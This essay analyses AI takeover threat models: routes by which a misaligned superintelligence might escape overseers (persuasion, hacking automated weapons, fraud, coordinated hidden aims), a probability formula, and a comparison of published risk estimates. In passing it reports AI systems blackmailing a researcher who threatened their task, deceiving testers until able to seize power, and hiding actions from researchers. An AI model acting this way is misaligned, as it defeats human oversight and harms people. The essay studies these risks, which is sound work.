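Defenders of the foom view can accept many of these objections and reply that overseers have to block every route, while a superintelligence needs only one that works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to computer security, where a defence must hold against even the strangest attack a clever opponent can find. There may also be routes nobody has thought of. Someone in the tenth century listing every way to cool a room would not have included air conditioning.

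On Nintil, Ricón accepts this for software, where a system can search through a vast number of possibilities and find something like the Pegasus flaw. He does not accept it for the world in general, because people now know the basic laws of physics, which people in the tenth century did not. He also doubts that any system could predict society well enough to start a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy, which was another writer's example.

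As the reply says, blocking one route does not make people safe, but the system has to complete every step of whichever route it takes. If each step of a ten-step plan has a 90% chance of working unnoticed, the whole plan has only about a 35% chance. A system that fails unnoticed can try again, so overseers gain most by catching failures.

Nearly all of the routes also require the system to hide its aims and to keep running on computers that people cannot or will not switch off. Because the routes share these steps, a company that guards its data centres well makes hacking, hiring and mass copying all harder. The risk estimate depends heavily on how many of the routes are independent.

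### Which versions need the manipulation assumption

| Version of the case | What it needs from people | Does it need the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed-off system gets out within days by talking | Release by people who know what it is | Yes |
| A connected system builds decisive new technology within weeks | Skilled laboratory work, done fast and without questions | Largely, unless a few experiments are enough or robots do the work |
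| A connected system hacks into automated weapons and factories | Flawed software, and armies that rely on it | No |
| A connected system gathers money, staff and machines over months or years | Employees and suppliers who don't know whom they serve | No, ordinary fraud may be enough |
| Huge numbers of AI workers turn on people together | Servers that stay on | No, but they must hide their aims and coordinate |
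| People gradually hand over decisions | Continued reliance | No |

Early arguments about boxing concerned the sealed-off system in the first row. Companies now routinely connect their systems to the internet, so fewer and fewer real systems fit that description. A critic who shows that overseers can resist persuasion has therefore answered the oldest form of the argument, but not most of the others.

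Ways of taking over without manipulation usually take longer, however. Companies, factories and people's reliance on the system all take time to build, and the system can make mistakes along the way that people notice. The main exception is hacking into weapons and factories that are already automated, and people can still decide how many of those to connect. Someone who gives up the manipulation assumption can still believe that a takeover is a serious danger, but has much less reason to believe that it would be over before anyone could respond.

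## Work out how far the assumption moves the risk estimate

Someone who stops believing that overseers are easy to manipulate should lower their estimate of the risk, but how far depends on what else they believe. For the fast-takeoff case, the premises set out earlier fit into a short formula:

risk = *s* × *g* × *c* × [*m* + (1 − *m*)*o*]

- *s* is the chance of a fast takeoff.
- *g* is the chance that the resulting system is misaligned and seeks power.
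- *m* is the chance that it gets past its overseers by manipulating them.
- *o* is the chance that another route works if manipulation fails.
- *c* is the chance that the result is permanent.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The part in square brackets is the chance that the system gets past people. Manipulation works with probability *m*. If it fails, the system finds another route with probability *o*.

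Suppose *s* is 0.8, *g* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.95. Nobody has measured these inputs or any of the others below. They illustrate what a confident defender of the foom view might believe.

If no other route exists (*o* = 0), a defender who sets *m* at 0.95 gets a risk of 65%, and lowering *m* to 0.1 cuts it to 7%. If other routes would work 80% of the time (*o* = 0.8), the same change cuts the risk only from 68% to 56%. The table adds two values of *o* in between and repeats the calculation for someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely.

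| Chance that another route works (*o*) | *s* = 0.8, *m* = 0.95 | *s* = 0.8, *m* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.1, *m* = 0.95 | *s* = 0.1, *m* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 7% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 19% | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 38% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 56% | 8.5% | 7.0% |

### Why the other routes matter so much

Rearranging the bracket explains the pattern. Since *m* + (1 − *m*)*o* equals *o* + (1 − *o*)*m*, the formula becomes

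risk = *sgc* × *o* + *sgc* × (1 − *o*) × *m*.

The first term does not contain *m*, so changing *m* cannot bring the risk below that term. In the second term, *m* is multiplied by 1 − *o*, so the sensitivity of the risk to *m* is proportional to 1 − *o*. When *o* is 0.8, a change of mind about manipulation moves the risk a fifth as far as it would if there were no other routes, or 12 points instead of 58.

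Even proof that manipulation always fails would not bring this defender's risk estimate below 55%. Persuading the defender to halve *s* would cut it from 68% to 34%. Critics who want to change a confident defender's mind may therefore do better to argue about speed or misalignment.

The formula treats manipulation and the other routes alike. A defender who sets *m* at 0.95 and gives up every other route loses only 3 points. So a defender can answer doubts about either manipulation or hacking by pointing to the other, without lowering the estimate much. Two separate ways to win are better than one, so this reply is reasonable even though it can look like evasion. The risk falls a long way only if both are unlikely to work. With *m* and *o* both at 0.1, it is 13%.

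### One belief behind several premises

Defenders often argue that manipulation and hacking would both work because the system would be vastly smarter than people. Suppose a defender is 60% sure the system would be that much smarter, and thinks manipulation and each of the other routes would work 95% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it weren't. Averaged over both cases, each route would work 61% of the time.

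If manipulation and the other routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 85%, because 1 − 0.39 × 0.39 is about 0.85. The right answer is 67%, because both will usually fail together if the system isn't vastly smarter. Treating them as independent counts the belief that the system is vastly smarter twice.

The effect on *o*, the chance that another route works, is larger. If manipulation fails, the system probably wasn't vastly smarter, and the defender's confidence that it was should drop from 60% to about 8%. That lowers *o* from 61% to about 17%.

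So the reason for lowering *m* matters. If someone lowers it because they come to agree with Grace that intelligence gives less power than people assume, they should lower *o* as well, and the bottom row of the table understates how far their estimate should fall. If they lower *m* because the company has started to require several approvals and a week's delay before any release, they have learned nothing about whether the system can hack a data centre, so *o* can stay where it was. Most of the evidence about persuasion gives no reason to change *o* either, because it concerns how people respond to arguments.

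Ignoring such links causes the opposite error when several things must all happen. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* gives the example of Sally Clark, an Englishwoman whose two baby sons died suddenly about a year apart. At her trial, an expert witness put the chance of one such death in a family like hers at about 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is right only if a first death makes a second no more likely, but siblings share genes and a home, which can make a second death more likely. A jury convicted Clark in 1999, and an appeal court cleared her in 2003.

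The premises of the foom case are linked in a similar way. A system that has just become superintelligent in a week and got past everyone guarding it is more likely to keep control than a typical AI system. Someone who estimates *c* without assuming that those earlier steps have happened will set it too low.

### What the formula leaves out

When *s* is 0.1, the fast-takeoff risk in the table never exceeds 8.5%, and changing *m* moves it by at most about 7 points. The change still removes the same proportion of the risk as before, which is nearly nine tenths when there are no other routes.

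The formula counts only disasters that follow a fast takeoff, so a low *s* does not mean that AI is safe. Grace lists two ways badly motivated AI systems might take control. The formula covers the first, in which they rapidly destroy humanity, but omits the second, in which they gradually gather power and resources because they use both better than people do.

Including the risk from a slow takeoff adds another term, (1 − *s*) × *L*, where *L* is the risk if takeoff is slow. Suppose *L* is 10%. The slow case then adds 2 percentage points when *s* is 0.8 and 9 when *s* is 0.1, which is more than the fast-takeoff risk anywhere in that half of the table. Someone who believes *m* is 0.1 and *o* is 0.8, and then lowers *s* from 0.8 to 0.1, should lower their total from 58% to 16%. Counting only the fast-takeoff risk would give 7%, which leaves out more than half of the remaining risk.

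People disagree about how large *L* should be. Hanson would make it small, since he expects machines to improve gradually and law, competition and politics to keep them in line. Someone who expects people to hand decisions over to machines until they can't take them back would make it much larger.

The formula also doesn't include a time limit, and it leaves out the risk from people who deliberately use AI to seize power or make weapons. Both omissions matter when comparing its result with published estimates.

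### What the published estimates rest on

MIRI gives one of the highest well-known figures. *The Problem*, an essay reviewed by Yudkowsky and Soares, appeared on MIRI's site in February 2025. It states that MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response soon. To get 90% from the formula alone, *s*, *g*, *c* and the bracket would each have to be about 97%. But MIRI's figure doesn't depend on a takeoff within months, so its leaders need not be that sure about speed.

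MIRI's reasons for expecting a superintelligence to win are mainly about technology. As a minimum, MIRI imagines it as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people and so do about two hundred years of work each week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to need fewer and to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which act faster. It also expects the system to try many routes at once. The essay describes a system that deceives its testers by behaving well until it can seize power, but doesn't discuss one that talks its overseers into releasing it. MIRI's position is therefore close to the bottom row of the table, and evidence that people resist persuasion should hardly change its estimate.

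Geoffrey Hinton's usual figure is much lower. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called this "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in October 2026 that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

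Hinton had already conceded part of Huang's point when he told the BBC in September that nobody really knew how to estimate the risk, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). He said that 10% seemed a reasonable guess and that saying 1% would be silly. He also said that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away and now thinks it may be ten years or less. Huang is right that the 10% isn't based on a calculation, but neither is a confident 0%, so his objection is no reason to prefer a lower number.

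Hinton's reasons do include manipulation. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, describes a September interview in which Hinton imagined that a moderately intelligent AI system tasked with reducing carbon dioxide might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. Hinton also mentioned an AI that tried to blackmail a researcher who threatened its task, and the agents that hid their actions in the July break-ins from researchers. These examples concern what systems are willing to do. He did not say how much of his 10% to 20% estimate depends on systems being good at manipulation, so it doesn't give a value for *m*.

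Christiano's estimates, described earlier, are the most recent. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he stressed he was speaking as a private citizen. His one in three chance of superintelligence within a year assumes that nobody slows down, but his 10% risk of takeover within a year doesn't. The 10% is also only a rough figure, so dividing it by the one in three to get 30% wouldn't reliably show how likely he thinks a superintelligence would be to take over.

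*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario from the same interview in which a swarm of agents inside an AI company takes control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. None of these steps involves persuading anyone, though Christiano has elsewhere described a system spreading confusion to stop a government from shutting it down. He is also pessimistic about *g*. Patel reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

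Hanson's 2017 essay gives no overall figure, though he wrote that he thought foom much less likely than Yudkowsky did. In a later podcast debate, he said it was "not at all crazy" to think people would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100. His doubts concern *s* and the date, so any value of *m* chosen for him would be a guess.

Surveys report average estimates without the reasons behind them. In late 2023 Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group of the same researchers estimated the chance of this happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so many of these answers must depend on how the question was worded.

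### Why worried and sceptical forecasters disagree

The most direct attempt to explain such gaps is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023, the institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

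The two groups read each other's arguments and worked together to find questions that could change their minds, but neither changed its view much. Of the questions they expected to have answers to by 2030, one of the best was expected to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap between them. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the study as a test of the limits of having opponents collaborate to find out why they disagree.

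The worried group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptics', and disagreement about manipulation alone would not produce a gap that large. Lowering *m* from 0.95 to 0.1 divides the risk by 9.5 if there are no other routes, and by only 1.2 if *o* is 0.8. The groups would have to disagree about other premises too. Four premises would be enough if the groups' estimates of each differed by a factor of 3.6.

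Part of the disagreement was about time. When the researchers asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The sceptics mostly expected any disaster to come later or to be something short of extinction.

The rest was harder to settle. Best of AI's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), a summary of a Vox article, mentions a basic disagreement about who has the burden of proof. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the choice as reasoning either from what is unusual about AI or from how often new technologies have caused catastrophes. People who take the first approach want to know why a more capable kind of agent would leave humans in charge, while those who take the second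 want to know why this forecast of doom should be right when earlier ones were wrong. Another persuasion trial would not answer either question.

AI has since progressed faster than the sceptics expected. The same guide reports a September 2025 follow-up, which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then happened. The experts had also underestimated progress. This is a reason to rely less on the sceptics' 0.12% where it assumes slow progress, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a powerful system would be misaligned or would win. The forecasts are also more than three years old, and the same people might give different numbers after the break-ins of 2026.

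### Long chains and long lists

Breaking an argument into steps can make almost anything look unlikely. The standard example is from 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total chance of less than 2%. As *the multiple stage fallacy* recounts, Trump then got through the first four. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

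*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's main explanation, which is that forecasters forget to use conditional probabilities. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than Silver first assumed, so the chances at the fifth should be higher. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that cautious people dislike giving high probabilities to single steps. The market's figure needed something like an 80% chance at one step and a 90% chance at the next, which can feel overconfident. A forecaster who refuses to go that high can make any conclusion as unlikely as they want by adding steps.

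A critic of foom could lower the risk estimate without meaning to by splitting the premise that takeoff is fast into a dozen claims about chips, data, experiments and so on. Giving each claim an 80% chance sounds generous, but multiplying them gives the premise a chance of about 7%.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) is a careful example of the method. Carlsmith gave six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplied them to get a risk of about 5% by 2070. One reader objected that this meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". The objection proves little by itself, since people are rightly 95% confident that many things won't happen, but it is useful to check the product against a direct judgement of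 the conclusion. Carlsmith later raised the figure to more than 10%.

Some forecasters think calling this a fallacy goes too far. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and good forecasters do it all the time. The mistakes are in the inputs, or in treating a step as necessary when it can be bypassed. Leaving *o* out of the formula above would be the second kind of mistake.

Defenders can make the reverse mistake by listing many ways for something to happen. Ten routes to takeover with a 15% chance each, treated as independent, give an *o* of 0.8. That total depends on how many routes someone lists and on whether they really are independent. As explained in the last section, nearly all of them require the system to hide its aims and to keep running. If it had only a 50% chance of doing both, those routes alone could not raise *o* above 0.5, however many were listed.

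Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, applies standard methods of uncertainty analysis to a model of this kind and concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe is below 3%. But when the inputs are uncertain, the average risk can be higher than that, and the average is what someone needs when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, and each is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. The risk of catastrophe is then below 1% in 11 cases out of 16, but it is 66% in one case, which helps bring the average to about 6%.

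### Estimates of different outcomes

People often put published figures side by side as if they answered one question. They don't, as the table shows.

| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership, 2025 | "Upward of 90%" | Human extinction | No aggressive policy response soon |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Within three years, at full speed |
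| Christiano, November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | Within a year |
| Hinton, 2026 | 10% to 20% | AI wipes out humanity | Coming decades |
| Worried experts, 2023 | 20% | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | None |
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 |

Christiano's estimate of about 50% is for a takeover, which he thinks is reasonably likely to kill many people but counts even if it doesn't. His figure and MIRI's 90% are therefore further apart as estimates of extinction than they look. They may be closer as estimates of what happens once somebody builds a superintelligence, because his figure also allows for the chance that nobody builds one within three years.

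Estimates of AI risk vary widely with the outcome being estimated, even when one person gives them all. In 2023 Christiano published estimates that, as Longterm Wiki notes, separated extinction from other catastrophes and from loss of control. He put the chance that humans would build AI systems that take over at 15%, or 22% including takeovers by systems that AI builds later. He put the chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future irreversibly within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. An article could quote any of the three as Christiano's estimate of AI risk. But more than half of the 46% would remain even if every AI system stayed under human control, because it comes from causes other than takeover.
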